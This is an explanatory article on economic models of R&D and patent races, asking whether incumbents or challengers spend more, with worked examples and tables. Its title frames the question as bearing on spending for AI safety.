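# Who invests more in an R&D race, the leader or the laggard, and what it means for spending on AI safety

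## What an R&D race is and how economists model it

An R&D race is a contest in which firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. Drug companies looking for the same treatment run such races, and so do manufacturers seeking the same patent, which is why economists often call them "patent races". Economists have built mathematical models of these races since the late 1970s, and many of the models bear on whether the leading firm spends more on research than the firm behind it. In some models the leader outspends its rivals and stays ahead, while in others the firm behind works harder and closes the gap. The answer matters for safety in any industry whose products can do serious harm, including AI, because a company that puts more money and staff into speed may have less of both for making its product safe.

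### Two ways of being ahead

The word "ahead" covers two different situations, and the literature often mixes them.

A firm can be ahead in the market, meaning it already earns money there. Suppose a town's only bakery and a newcomer who wants to open across the street are both trying to develop a loaf that stays fresh for a week. The bakery is the incumbent because it already sells bread in the town, and the newcomer is the challenger, whichever of them is closer to the recipe.

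A firm can also be ahead in the research. For example, two school teams might be building robots for the same competition. If one team's robot already walks and the other's is still in pieces, the first team is the leader and the second is the laggard. Neither team is an incumbent, because neither sells robots.

The race between Genzyme and Novazyme, whose merger the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed in 2003 and 2004, was of this second sort. Shapiro (2012) recounts in *Competition and Innovation* that they were the only two companies working on enzyme replacement for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The first to succeed would have created a new market, so neither had existing sales of such a therapy to defend.

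Incumbency and a research lead affect a firm's spending in different ways. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, points out that an incumbent may shut out a challenger because the incumbent has more to gain from winning, whereas a research leader may shut out a laggard because the laggard has no hope of overtaking it. The two advantages can also combine. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis covering most of the early models, finds that a firm's strength in a race depends on its distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. An incumbent with a lot to protect may therefore be in the stronger position even if it is slightly behind.

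### The building blocks

The prize, usually written V, is the value of the profits the winner will earn, measured at the date of the discovery. In the simplest models, the losers get nothing.

Spending more on R&D raises a firm's chance of making a discovery soon but does not guarantee one. Economists measure that chance with the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The same mathematics applies whether the event is a discovery or a disaster. If a firm's hazard rate is a constant x, the probability that it has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−xt), and its average wait is 1/x. For example, a hazard rate of 0.2 a year means an average wait of five years and about an 18 per cent chance of success in the first year. When the hazard rate is constant, a firm that has searched for ten years without success can expect to wait as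 long as a firm that starts today and spends at the same rate.

When several firms search independently, their hazard rates add. Suppose one firm has a rate of 0.2 a year and its only rival has a rate of 0.3. The combined rate is 0.5, so the average wait until one of them succeeds is two years, and the first firm wins with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40 per cent.

Firms also discount, which means that they count later money as worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $100 million in two years is worth about $90 million today. With r for the discount rate and a for the combined hazard rate of the rivals, a firm's chance at the prize is worth

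x·V / (r + a + x)

before it pays for any research. For the firm with the rate of 0.2 and a prize of $100 million, that comes to about $36 million.

The formula includes the rivals' hazard rate, so a firm can't choose its spending sensibly without a view of what the others will do. Economists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of spending levels at which no firm would gain by changing its own spending alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the firms or for anyone else.

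How much the winner earns depends on whether the old technology still competes with the new one. Suppose every firm can make a product for $10, and one firm finds a process that cuts the cost to $2. If the monopoly price, meaning the most profitable price for a seller with no competition, is now $7, the old producers cannot compete because they would lose money selling below $10. Economists call such an innovation drastic because its owner can charge the full monopoly price. If the new process only cuts the cost to $9, the owner might want to charge $10.50, but the old producers would undercut that price. The innovation is then non-drastic, and competition from the old technology limits what the winner can earn. Several later disagreements about who spends more depend on which case a model assumes.

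### A race between equals

The first full models left out who is ahead. *The Timing of Innovation*, a handbook survey (Reinganum, 1989), groups them as symmetric models, in which all the firms are alike, the first to invent gets the whole reward, and nothing spills over to the others. These models can show how the number of rivals changes spending.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, has each firm make a single payment at the start. The payment buys a hazard rate, with diminishing returns at least after some point, and the firm then waits. In the notation of Vickers, where c(x) is the cost of a hazard rate x, each firm chooses x to maximise

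x·V / (r + a + x) − c(x).

As the number of firms rises, each one spends less, because its chance of winning falls and it can't recover the money whether it wins or loses. The first discovery still comes sooner on average, because each firm cuts its effort by too little to offset the newcomers' effort, so the combined hazard rate rises.

A year later Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption. In their version a firm may pay a fixed sum f at the start, but it mainly pays a running cost, which stops as soon as anybody makes the discovery. Each firm now maximises

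(x·V − c(x)) / (r + a + x) − f,

and the result for spending per firm turns round: with more rivals, each firm spends at a faster rate.

A firm that wins the race gains the prize but gives up the value of still being in the race. It therefore raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as the difference between the two. Extra rivals make staying in the race worth less, which widens that difference, so the firm increases its effort. The running cost is also less of a burden than it looks, because a crowded race ends early and spending stops when it does.

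An example with a prize of $100 million and a discount rate of 5 per cent shows how much the two models differ. A hazard rate of x costs 300x² million dollars once in the model with a single payment, and 150x² million dollars a year in the model with a running cost and no fixed sum. Solving for the equilibrium gives these figures.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment: outlay per firm | $12.3m | $7.6m |
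| Single payment: average wait for the discovery | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Running cost: spending rate per firm | $8.4m a year | $13.3m a year |
| Running cost: average wait for the discovery | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Running cost: expected total outlay per firm | $17.7m | $8.9m |

In the last row, one paper measures spending as a lump sum and the other as a rate, so, as Vickers warned, their results should not be read as contradictory. A firm can spend at a higher rate and still spend less in total if the race becomes short enough, as happens here. Both models lead to the same conclusion about the date of discovery.

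With a single payment and the same numbers, a firm with no rival would spend about $8.8 million, less than either firm in a race of two. Loury's finding that additional rivals lower each firm's spending therefore applies only when there are already at least two firms, and it is consistent with the idea that a first rival leads a monopolist to spend more.

Real research has both sunk costs, such as a laboratory building, and ongoing costs, such as researchers' pay, which a firm can stop once the race is over. Vickers sketches a model with both and finds that more rivals could raise or lower each firm's spending. Later work did not settle the question. *The Economics of Knowledge* (Pollock, 2008), a review of the theory, lists models in which spending per firm falls with the number of firms, models in which it rises, and one in which it does not change. Whether more competition means more R&D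 per firm therefore depends on the assumptions about costs and rewards.

### Too much research, or too little

Lee and Wilde list four of Loury's conclusions and report that two depend on how firms pay for research: the fall in spending per firm, and the claim that firms run their research below its most efficient scale. The other two are that, for a given number of firms, each spends more than is best for society, and that free entry brings in too many firms where research has increasing returns at first.

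Both kinds of waste have the same cause. When a firm raises its hazard rate, it brings the discovery forward, which benefits everybody, and takes some of the chance of winning away from its rivals, which benefits only itself. The firm counts both benefits, while a planner would count only the first. In the five-firm example with a single payment, a planner who also valued the discovery at $100 million would have each firm spend about $1.2 million, instead of the $7.6 million each spends in the race. Society would wait about three years for the discovery instead of one and a quarter, but the savings would more than make up for the delay. Entry adds to the problem, because a new firm joins whenever its own expected profit is positive, even if most of that profit would otherwise have gone to firms already in the race.

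The economist Yoram Barzel, whom Pollock quotes, argued in 1968 that competition to be first can lead to "premature applications of discoveries". A firm that waited for the best moment would lose the prize to a rival that moved sooner.

These results assume the prize is worth as much to society as to the winner, which is often false. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, expected the opposite error, too little research. One of his reasons is that nobody can fully insure a research project against failure, because the insurance would weaken the incentive to succeed. Another is that knowledge is hard to own. If a firm finds that some metal resists high heat, a second inventor may use that result without paying for it by testing chemically related metals. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have it, and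 by then they don't need to pay.

Competition for the prize pushes R&D spending up, while the leakage of benefits to others pushes it down. Pollock concludes that spending can be too high or too low, depending on the model. According to Gilbert, most studies find that research returns more to society than to the firm that pays for it, which gives some support to Arrow's side as an average across the economy. There could still be serious overspending in a particular race where the winner takes nearly everything.

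### Schumpeter and Arrow

An older dispute about which kind of firm innovates more underlies the race models. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms contributed more to technical progress than small firms in fierce competition did. In his view, large firms had more money for research, and the prospect of a temporary monopoly made research worth paying for. Arrow held that competition gives firms a stronger incentive to innovate, because a monopolist already earns profits that an invention would partly replace.

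The evidence does not support Schumpeter's claim as a general rule. In *Innovation and Market Structure*, a survey of the subject, Federal Trade Commission economist Morkre (1983) found that firms generally did not need great size or monopoly power to innovate. He cited Texas Instruments and Xerox, which began small and grew through their inventions. Morkre acknowledged that very large projects may be too large for small firms, and he found that industries made up of a great many tiny firms were usually poor at developing new products.

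Shapiro argues that Arrow's and Schumpeter's positions are compatible because Arrow is concerned with profits before the discovery and Schumpeter with profits after it. In Arrow's argument, a firm with few sales today has more to gain from a discovery. Schumpeter adds that a firm will not invest if it expects imitators to take away its reward. The incentive to invest is therefore strongest for a firm that has little existing profit to lose and expects to keep much of the profit from its discovery.

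Neither man's argument settles what happens when an incumbent and a challenger pursue the same invention. As Gilbert notes, Arrow's monopolist faces no competition even for the new technology, so it only compares its profits with and without the invention. It does not have to consider what it would lose if another firm invented it first.

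## Why a monopolist may outspend its challengers

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added that loss to the calculation in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). They asked how much a monopolist would pay for a new technology that a challenger would otherwise get. Under fairly ordinary conditions, the monopolist would pay more than any challenger because it would be protecting its hold on a whole market, of which a challenger could hope to win only a share.

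### Bidding for an invention

Chance plays no role in their model. Spending more brings the discovery forward, and the firm that spends the most makes it first and gets a patent that never expires. Nobody can invent a way around the patent, and the firm that owns the old technology can still use it. Gilbert notes in his survey that such a race works like an auction, with R&D budgets as the bids.

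Suppose buyers will take Q units of a product at a price of 100 − Q, and a monopolist makes it at a cost of 60 a unit. The monopolist does best by selling 20 units at a price of 80, and earns 400. A new process would cut the unit cost to 50, and the monopolist would then sell 25 units at 75 and earn 625. These profits, and those below, are totals over the life of the patent in millions of dollars, so they can be compared directly with an R&D budget.

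If a challenger wins the patent, it shares the market with the incumbent. The challenger's unit cost is 50 and the incumbent's is 60. Assume Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses its output given the other's. With this demand, a firm with unit cost c whose rival has unit cost k sells (100 − 2c + k)/3 units, and its profit is the square of that number. The challenger therefore sells 20 units and earns 400, while the incumbent sells 10 units and earns 100.

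The challenger earns 400 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will bid up to 400. The incumbent earns 625 if it wins and 100 if it loses, so it will bid up to 525. It can win by spending slightly more than 400, which leaves it with about 225.

Arrow's replacement effect gives the opposite ranking from the same figures, because a monopolist with no challenger would gain only 225 on top of the 400 it already earns. Once a challenger is in the race, the monopolist can no longer count on keeping the 400 if it does nothing. The threat of entry raises the most it will spend from 225 to 525 and leaves it worse off than before the race began.

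The incumbent outbids the challenger whenever

monopoly profit with the new technology − incumbent's duopoly profit > challenger's duopoly profit.

Rearranging the terms shows that the monopolist bids more than the challenger when one monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together, which is called the efficiency effect. In the example, the monopolist earns 625 and the two competitors together earn 500, and the difference of 125 is also the difference between the two bids. *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2022) quotes the original article as stating that the monopolist spends more "if entry results in any reduction of total profits below the joint maximization level".

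How much more the incumbent would bid than the challenger depends on how hard the two firms would compete after entry. If they competed on price instead of output, the challenger would charge just under 60 and earn about 400, but the incumbent would earn nothing, so it would bid up to 625. If they colluded perfectly, they would earn a combined 625 and bid the same amount.

The size of the innovation matters too. The table varies only the unit cost of the new process, with the same demand, old cost of 60 and Cournot competition.

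| New unit cost | Monopoly profit | Incumbent's duopoly profit | Challenger's duopoly profit | Incumbent's highest bid | Challenger's highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 400 | 225 | 100 | 175 | 100 |
| 60 | 400 | 178 | 178 | 222 | 178 |
| 50 | 625 | 100 | 400 | 525 | 400 |
| 40 | 900 | 44 | 711 | 856 | 711 |
| 30 | 1,225 | 11 | 1,111 | 1,214 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 2,025 | 0 | 2,025 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

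In the last row the innovation is drastic, because the winner's monopoly price of 55 would be below the old producer's unit cost of 60. The winner gets the whole market and the loser gets nothing, so the two firms bid the same amount. The same is true in this market for any new process with a unit cost of 20 or less. The incumbent therefore has an advantage only when the innovation is small enough to leave the old technology some value.

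### Patents that nobody uses

The first two rows of the table cover processes the monopolist would never use. The one with a unit cost of 60 is no better than the process it already has, and the one with a unit cost of 65 is worse. The monopolist would still outbid a challenger for both, because a challenger could use even an inferior process to enter the market.

Economists use the term "sleeping patent" for a patent that its owner leaves unused. A monopolist with no fear of entry would not spend money on an invention it had no plan to use, but one that faces entry can gain by doing so because the patent keeps a competitor out. For the process with a unit cost of 65, the incumbent can spend just over 100 on research that it will shelve and keep almost 300 of its 400, whereas letting the challenger in would leave it with 225. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) credit Gilbert and Newbery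 with this idea and list later work on patents that firms hold unused to keep competitors out. An unused patent is weak evidence of this motive by itself, since many inventions turn out not to be worth developing.

An incumbent can also outspend a challenger when it is worse at research, so its higher spending doesn't prove that it is the better researcher. Suppose a challenger could develop the process with a unit cost of 50 by a certain date for $400 million, while the incumbent's less able laboratory would need $500 million to do so by the same date. The incumbent still goes ahead, because winning is worth $525 million to it. Society gets the same invention at the same time for $100 million more, and the market stays a monopoly.

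### Selling the patent

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their argument tacitly assumes the winner must keep its patent. If the challenger can sell the patent, the incentives change. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, regard such a sale as the natural outcome, because a single owner of both technologies earns more than two competitors do.

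In the example, a sale raises total profit from 500 to 625, which leaves the firms 125 to divide. If they split it equally, a challenger that wins the patent and sells it ends up with 462.5, which is the 400 it could earn by competing plus half the gain. An incumbent that loses the race and buys the patent ends up with 162.5 instead of 100. The incumbent would earn 625 by winning the race itself, so winning is worth 625 − 162.5 = 462.5 to it. The two firms' bids are therefore equal. This holds however they divide the gain, because each extra dollar the challenger could get from the sale is a dollar the incumbent saves by winning.

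When both firms value the patent equally, the one that can do the research for less wins. Salant concluded that a more efficient challenger always wins the race and that pre-emptive patenting never happens. One firm still ends up controlling the whole market, but it could be either of them, since the challenger could just as well buy the incumbent's patent. Salant therefore disputes the claim about who does the research, but not the prediction that the market will remain a monopoly.

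Gilbert and Newbery replied to the journal version, Salant's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984). In a later survey, Gilbert lists the absence of such bargaining among the assumptions their result depends on. He thereby accepts the logic of the objection but leaves open how often it applies.

How far the incumbent's highest bid exceeds the challenger's depends on how reliably the firms can make a deal. If legal costs and arguments over the price would use up 50 of the 125, the difference is 50. If a sale costs nothing to arrange but the competition authorities have an even chance of blocking it, the difference is 62.5. If they are certain to block it, the difference is the full 125. A government might ban incumbents from buying out successful challengers to protect competition, but the ban would give the incumbent a stronger reason to invent first.

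### When keeping challengers out costs too much

Having more challengers does not by itself make the auction more expensive. If ten firms want the same patent and each values it at 400, the incumbent still needs to bid only slightly more than 400. The incumbent has to pay more in total when there are several inventions that would each let a challenger in.

Suppose three separate processes each achieve a unit cost of 50. A challenger that got one while the incumbent held the other two would earn about 278, so the incumbent would have to spend at least that much on each process. The total of about 833 is more than the 625 that the monopoly is worth. If there were only two such processes, the incumbent could just afford to keep both, for about 556. Gilbert therefore lists, as one of the conditions for pre-emption, that the patented technology is the only way into the market. He also notes that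 patents give little protection in many industries.

Existing competition also weakens the motive. Suppose two established firms, each with a unit cost of 60, face an outsider in a race for a process that cuts the cost to 59. Either established firm would bid only about 101 to keep the outsider away, because it would pay the whole cost of exclusion but share the benefit with its rival. The outsider would bid up to about 116. A monopolist in the same position would bid about 251, against the outsider's 196. This fits Vickers's result, reported by Gilbert, that in a Cournot market with several established firms, a newcomer bids more than they do for a process that lowers costs only a little. "Incumbent" in this argument therefore means a monopolist or something close to one, and the conclusion may not hold in a market that several large firms share.

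The monopolist must also be able to run the new technology as well as a newcomer could. Gilbert and Newbery assumed that it could, and Delbono and Lambertini examined the case where it can't. In their model the invention is a second product, and making both products in one firm may add to costs. Suppose each product's price is 10 minus its own output minus half the other's output. Production is free, except that a firm making both products has an extra cost of half the two outputs multiplied together. Two competing firms would earn 16 each. A monopolist selling both products would earn about 28.6, which is 12.6 more than it would earn if the challenger won the patent. It would therefore bid at most 12.6, while the challenger would bid up to 16 and win.

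A sleeping patent becomes possible again when the two products are closer substitutes. If each product's price falls by 0.9 for every unit of the other sold, a monopolist selling only its old product earns 25, while two competitors would earn about 23.8 between them. The incumbent then wins the auction even if making both products would be prohibitively expensive, because it can shelve the new one. Delbono and Lambertini also studied cheaper ways of making the same product when each extra unit costs more than the last. There, the monopolist can always outbid the challenger, though it may have to keep its old plant running alongside the new one to afford the bid.

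The most criticized assumption is that the highest spender is certain to win. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion using a model in which discovery depends partly on chance.

### Committing to spend first

An incumbent may also have the advantage of committing money before its challengers decide what to do. To deter them, the commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse, such as a finished laboratory or a large research staff on long contracts. An announcement would not deter challengers who expected the incumbent to cut its budget once a rival appeared.

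Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, finds that moving first helps only when there are three or more players. In his model, identical players spend in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones have spent, and a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total. With two players, the order makes no difference. If the prize is $100 million, each spends $25 million whether they move together or one after the other. With three or more, earlier movers spend more and earn more than later ones, because a large early outlay discourages those who follow. For the same prize, three firms moving in turn spend about $36 million, $26 million and $17 million, compared with $22 million each if they move together.

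The first firm has an expected profit of $9.6 million, more than either of the other two, but it would have made $11.1 million if no firm had seen another's spending. Being first in an open contest can therefore be worse than being equal in a secret one, because openness raises total spending from about $67 million to $79 million, which uses up more of the prize.

Commitment gives the first firm a bigger advantage when its rival must pay to enter. In the two-firm version, suppose the second firm must pay $4 million before it can compete. If the first firm commits $64 million, the second can earn at most $4 million before the fee, so it gains nothing by entering. The first firm then wins for certain and keeps $36 million, compared with $25 million if it had spent $25 million and let the rival in.

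If entry costs $1 million, the first firm would have to spend $81 million to keep a single rival out. That would leave it only $19 million, so it does better to let the rival in. But if any number of rivals can enter for $1 million each, the first firm could earn at most about $13 million while letting anyone in, so it should spend the $81 million to keep them all out.

Easy entry can therefore make an incumbent more aggressive. Etro (2004), in *Innovation by Leaders*, shows that this also happens in a race over time, with running costs of the kind Lee and Wilde described. His leader is an incumbent that already earns profit from a patent and sets its R&D budget before the challengers do. The innovation is drastic, so Gilbert and Newbery's efficiency effect gives the incumbent no advantage. Every firm pays a fixed sum f to take part.

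Etro finds that when the number of challengers is fixed, an incumbent that moves first spends less than any of them, and less than it would if all the firms chose at the same time. In this kind of race, firms respond to a rival's higher spending by raising their own, so an incumbent that holds back slows everyone down and collects its current profit for longer. The result differs in Hinnosaar's contests, where heavy early spending causes later players to cut back. Whether moving first makes an incumbent spend more therefore depends partly on how its rivals would respond, which may be hard to know in advance.

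Free entry removes the replacement effect, which is the incumbent's reason to hold back on research. Challengers keep joining until the next one would only break even, and that condition fixes the combined hazard rate of all the firms in the race. If the incumbent does more research, fewer challengers join and the combined rate stays the same, so its current patent lasts just as long on average whatever it spends.

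Let c′(x) be the running cost of raising a firm's hazard rate x by a little more, measured per unit. In equilibrium

challenger: c′(x) = V − f

incumbent: c′(x) = V.

As in Lee and Wilde's model, a challenger deciding how much to invest subtracts the value of still being in the race from the prize, and free entry holds that value at f, the cost of entry. The incumbent moves first and knows that its effort will displace an equal amount of effort by others, so it doesn't subtract this value.

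Suppose the entry fee is $10 million, with the earlier figures of a $100 million prize, a 5 per cent discount rate and a running cost of 150x² million dollars a year. Each challenger then spends $13.5 million a year and the incumbent spends $16.7 million. When the incumbent takes part, the number of challengers falls from roughly five to four, and the average wait for the discovery stays at about seven and a half months despite the incumbent's extra spending.

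In this example, the incumbent is only about $0.1 million better off than if it stayed out of the race, so it would stay out if its laboratory were slightly less productive. The gap between its spending and each challenger's also shrinks as entry becomes cheaper. With a fee of $1 million, each challenger spends $16.3 million a year, almost as much as the incumbent. Etro's model explains why a monopolist might stay in a race that the replacement effect would otherwise have driven it out of, but it gives much less reason to expect the monopolist to outspend each challenger by a wide margin.

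The margin is larger for a non-drastic innovation, because the efficiency effect then adds to the advantage of moving first. Etro extends the argument beyond patent races in two other papers. *Stackelberg Competition with Endogenous Entry* covers contests in general, where a first mover facing free entry spends more than each follower. When firms compete on output, it can be worth shutting out every follower if the products are close substitutes and marginal costs are constant or falling. *Aggressive leaders* (Etro, 2006) treats cost-cutting research as the commitment. A market leader spends more on this research than it otherwise would so that it can later undercut the firms that enter.

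If the assumptions of *Innovation by Leaders* hold, a monopolist that keeps winning may be a sign of free entry, and frequent changes of leader may be a sign of barriers to entry, which is the opposite of how most people would read them. Etro accepts that whether incumbents move first is an empirical question. If a challenger commits first instead, it becomes the high spender and the incumbent does no research. Etro also treats the number of firms as if it could be a fraction, which is a reasonable approximation when entry costs are low and many firms take part. When the entry cost is high and the existing patent is very profitable, he could not rule out cases in which the incumbent spends less than the others. The result also depends on a single winner taking the prize, and *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* argues that the prediction may change when firms share the reward.

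## Why a challenger may outspend the incumbent

The monopolist has a reason to pre-empt only if a challenger would otherwise make the invention. Without that threat, the monopolist has less to gain than a newcomer because of the replacement effect. In the auction example, the process that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 50 is worth 225 to the monopolist and 400 to a new firm.

### The replacement effect

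Arrow compared the monopolist with an inventor who licenses the process to a competitive industry. Competition has already pushed that industry's price down to the unit cost of 60, and buyers take 40 units. The inventor can charge producers a royalty equal to the whole cost saving of 10 a unit and collect 400. The monopolist also saves 10 a unit, but it limits output to keep its price up and would make only 25 units with the new process, so its gain can't exceed 250. Arrow proved that the inventor always gains more than the monopolist if unit costs are constant and each extra unit sold brings in less revenue than the one before.

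The replacement effect is proportionally largest for small inventions. A process with a unit cost of 59 is worth about 20 to the monopolist and 40 to the inventor. A process with a unit cost of 10 is worth 1,625 to the monopolist and 2,025 to the inventor. The difference is then 400, which is all of the monopolist's old profit, but the inventor's gain is only about a quarter larger than the monopolist's.

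The argument applies only partly to new products. Gilbert points out that a monopolist with two products can sell the better one to customers who will pay more and the cheaper one to the rest, which a newcomer with a single product can't do. Competing firms that sell different products also tend to earn some profit, so they too have profits to lose. The newcomer's advantage is clearest when competition in the old product is fierce and the new product makes the old one obsolete.

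According to Moresi and Schwartz's *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (2023), whether a secure monopolist can gain more from a new product than a challenger depends largely on whether buyers agree about which product is better. If some buyers prefer white bread and others prefer rye, a monopolist selling one can gain more from adding the other than a challenger that would have to compete with the monopolist's bread. If everyone thinks the new product is better, Moresi and Schwartz find that the monopolist cannot gain more. This appears to conflict with a 1998 model by Greenstein and Ramey, which Gilbert describes, in which every buyer prefers the new product and the monopolist can still gain more.

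### A race that depends on chance

Gilbert and Newbery had argued informally that a monopolist would also outspend a challenger when research is uncertain. Reinganum examined that claim in 1983 with a model in which each firm pays a running cost, as in Lee and Wilde's model, and its spending determines its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if no one has yet. The two firms choose their spending at the same time, and the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one of them succeeds.

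The incumbent's existing profit ends whichever firm wins the race. If the incumbent spends a little less on R&D, it is less likely to win, but it can expect to collect that profit for longer. A challenger has no existing profit to prolong, so it lacks this reason to spend less.

Suppose the profits in the example are now yearly sums, in millions of dollars, that last for ever. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a profit of 1 a year is worth 10 today. An incumbent that wins the race is therefore worth 6,250. If the challenger wins, the challenger is worth 4,000 and the incumbent 1,000. With x for the incumbent's hazard rate, y for the challenger's and c for the running cost of research, the value of being in the race is

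incumbent: (400 + 6,250x + 1,000y − c(x)) / (0.1 + x + y)

challenger: (4,000y − c(y)) / (0.1 + x + y).

The 400 is the incumbent's income while it waits. As in Lee and Wilde's model, a firm's reason to try harder is the value of winning minus the value of still being in the race. Research costs are the same for both firms when they try equally hard, so the comparison can leave them out. What remains of each firm's gain from winning is

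incumbent: (225 + 5,250y) / (0.1 + x + y)

challenger: (400 + 4,000x) / (0.1 + x + y).

Both earlier arguments appear in these formulas. The 225 and 400 are the gains in Arrow's comparison, where no rival can make the invention. The 5,250 and 4,000 are the most each firm would bid in Gilbert and Newbery's auction, now that the profits last for ever. The bids have more weight when the rival's hazard rate is higher.

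Suppose each firm has a hazard rate of 0.05 a year, so the average wait until one of them makes the discovery is ten years. Compared with continuing the race, winning is then worth about 2,440 more to the incumbent and 3,000 more to the challenger, so the challenger has the stronger reason to try harder. If each firm's rate is 0.2 a year, the average wait is two and a half years, and winning is worth 2,550 more to the incumbent and 2,400 more to the challenger, so the incumbent has the stronger reason. The two gains are equal when each firm's rate is 0.14.

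In this example, that threshold is 1.4 times the interest rate, so at 5 per cent it would be 0.07. A lower interest rate makes distant profits worth more today, and the incumbent has more of them to protect.

In this model, a slow race is also unpredictable. When the average wait is ten years, there is about a 10 per cent chance of a discovery in the first year and about a 14 per cent chance of none in the first twenty. The model therefore can't separate the effects of a long wait from those of an uncertain one. Together they favour the challenger, while a quick race with a nearly certain finish is closer to the auction and favours the incumbent.

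### How the size of the invention matters

The threshold also depends on how good the new process is. The table uses the same market, with an old unit cost of 60, Cournot competition after entry and an interest rate of 10 per cent. The second column shows how much more the challenger would gain than the incumbent if neither firm had a rival. The third shows the efficiency effect, the profit that competition between the two firms would destroy. The threshold is the second column divided by the third, multiplied by the interest rate.

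| New unit cost | Challenger's extra gain with no rival, a year | Efficiency effect, a year | Hazard rate above which the incumbent gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100 | 75 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 178 | 44 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 175 | 125 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 211 | 144 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 286 | 103 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 400 | 0 | none |

When the innovation is drastic, as in the last row, the incumbent never has more to gain than the challenger. If each firm has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the challenger gains 12,150 by winning rather than continuing the race, and the incumbent gains 11,350. The difference of 800 is the incumbent's yearly profit of 400 divided by 0.5, the sum of the interest rate and the two hazard rates. A faster race makes the difference smaller but can't reverse it.

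Among processes that improve on the old one, the incumbent does best with a moderate improvement. If the new process is only slightly better, two competing firms would together earn almost as much as a monopolist, so the incumbent has less reason to keep the challenger out. If it is much better, a challenger that won the race would have nearly the whole market to itself, so competition would reduce total profit only slightly. These thresholds assume Cournot competition. If the firms instead competed on price after entry, the threshold for the process with a unit cost of 50 would fall from 0.14 to 0.08, because an incumbent that lost the race would earn nothing.

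The first row is a sleeping patent, an invention that the incumbent patents but plans to shelve. The less likely the challenger is to succeed, the less the incumbent will spend on such an invention.

### What the firms actually spend

Comparing gains at equal effort shows which firm has the stronger incentive to invest, but not how much each will spend. Reinganum proved that, for drastic innovations, the incumbent invests less than the challenger in equilibrium.

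Vickers gives a short proof. Both firms want the same prize, so the one with less to lose by leaving the race invests more. Suppose the incumbent invested at least as much as the challenger. Being in the race would then be worth no more to the incumbent than to the challenger. But the incumbent could always match the challenger's effort and be better off than the challenger, because it also has its current profit. This is a contradiction, so the incumbent must invest less.

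The incumbent therefore makes the discovery less than half the time. Against three identical challengers, its chance is below one in four. Reinganum concluded that lasting monopoly was much less of a worry than Gilbert and Newbery's analysis suggested. In 1985, as Gilbert recounts, she extended the model to a series of drastic innovations in which each winner becomes the next incumbent. In this extended model, the incumbent invests less than each challenger, so a monopoly is likely to change hands often.

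The proof doesn't show how much less the incumbent invests. Suppose a hazard rate of x costs 30,000x² million dollars a year in a difficult field and a tenth of that in an easy one. Solving for the equilibrium gives these figures.

| | Unit cost cut to 50, difficult field | Unit cost cut to 50, easy field | Unit cost cut to 10, difficult field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's spending | $69m a year | $874m a year | $1,688m a year |
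| Challenger's spending | $94m a year | $702m a year | $1,831m a year |
| Incumbent's chance of winning | 46% | 53% | 49% |
| Average wait for the discovery | 9.6 years | 1 year | 2.1 years |

For the moderate invention, the challenger outspends the incumbent by 36 per cent in the difficult field, but the incumbent outspends the challenger by about 25 per cent in the easy one. For the drastic invention, the challenger spends only 8 per cent more than the incumbent, because the 400 a year the incumbent already earns is small compared with the prize of 2,025 a year.

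The difference in spending can be much wider when a drastic innovation adds little to the market's profits. Suppose a new product would make the old one worthless but earn its owner only 450 a year. In the difficult field, the challenger would spend about $111 million a year and the incumbent about $28 million, because the incumbent already has most of what it could win. Predicting spending therefore requires knowing how the new profit compares with the old, as well as whether the innovation is drastic.

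Reinganum's result extends to some nearly drastic innovations, but not to all non-drastic ones. Gilbert reports that when the old technology is still a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct plausible cases in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the challenger's rate.

### The exchange of 1984

Reinganum argued that, for sufficiently radical inventions, her result differed from Gilbert and Newbery's because of uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery replied in the *American Economic Review* in March 1984 that the order of moves mattered too. In their model the incumbent could commit its budget before the challenger, while in hers the two firms choose at the same time. They constructed an example with simultaneous choices and no uncertainty in which the challenger is more likely to win.

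Vickers, who reviewed the exchange a year later, agreed that Reinganum had overstated the role of uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery's example shows that certainty is not enough to produce pre-emption, and Vickers thought it clear that an incumbent might pre-empt in an uncertain race if it could commit first. But he also accepted that Reinganum had found a real reason for an incumbent to hold back, one that remains even if the order of moves changes.

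The two sides then disagreed about who would move first in practice. Gilbert and Newbery thought the incumbent had a natural head start because it was already in the market, so the main question was whether anyone would believe its commitment. Reinganum replied that the case for the challenger was equally good, since an incumbent may not know that a challenger exists until the challenger has invested. Vickers found this a powerful point, although in both models the incumbent knows about the challenger from the start. He added that economists who study price wars against new entrants normally assume that the entrant moves first.

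Vickers points out that moving first is a handicap for the incumbent in the auction. It has to commit enough money to beat any bid the challenger could afford. If the challenger goes first, it knows the incumbent would top any bid worth making, so it stays out and the incumbent wins for almost nothing. The incumbent wins in either order, but it is no longer sure to win if the two bid simultaneously, because no pair of fixed bids is then stable.

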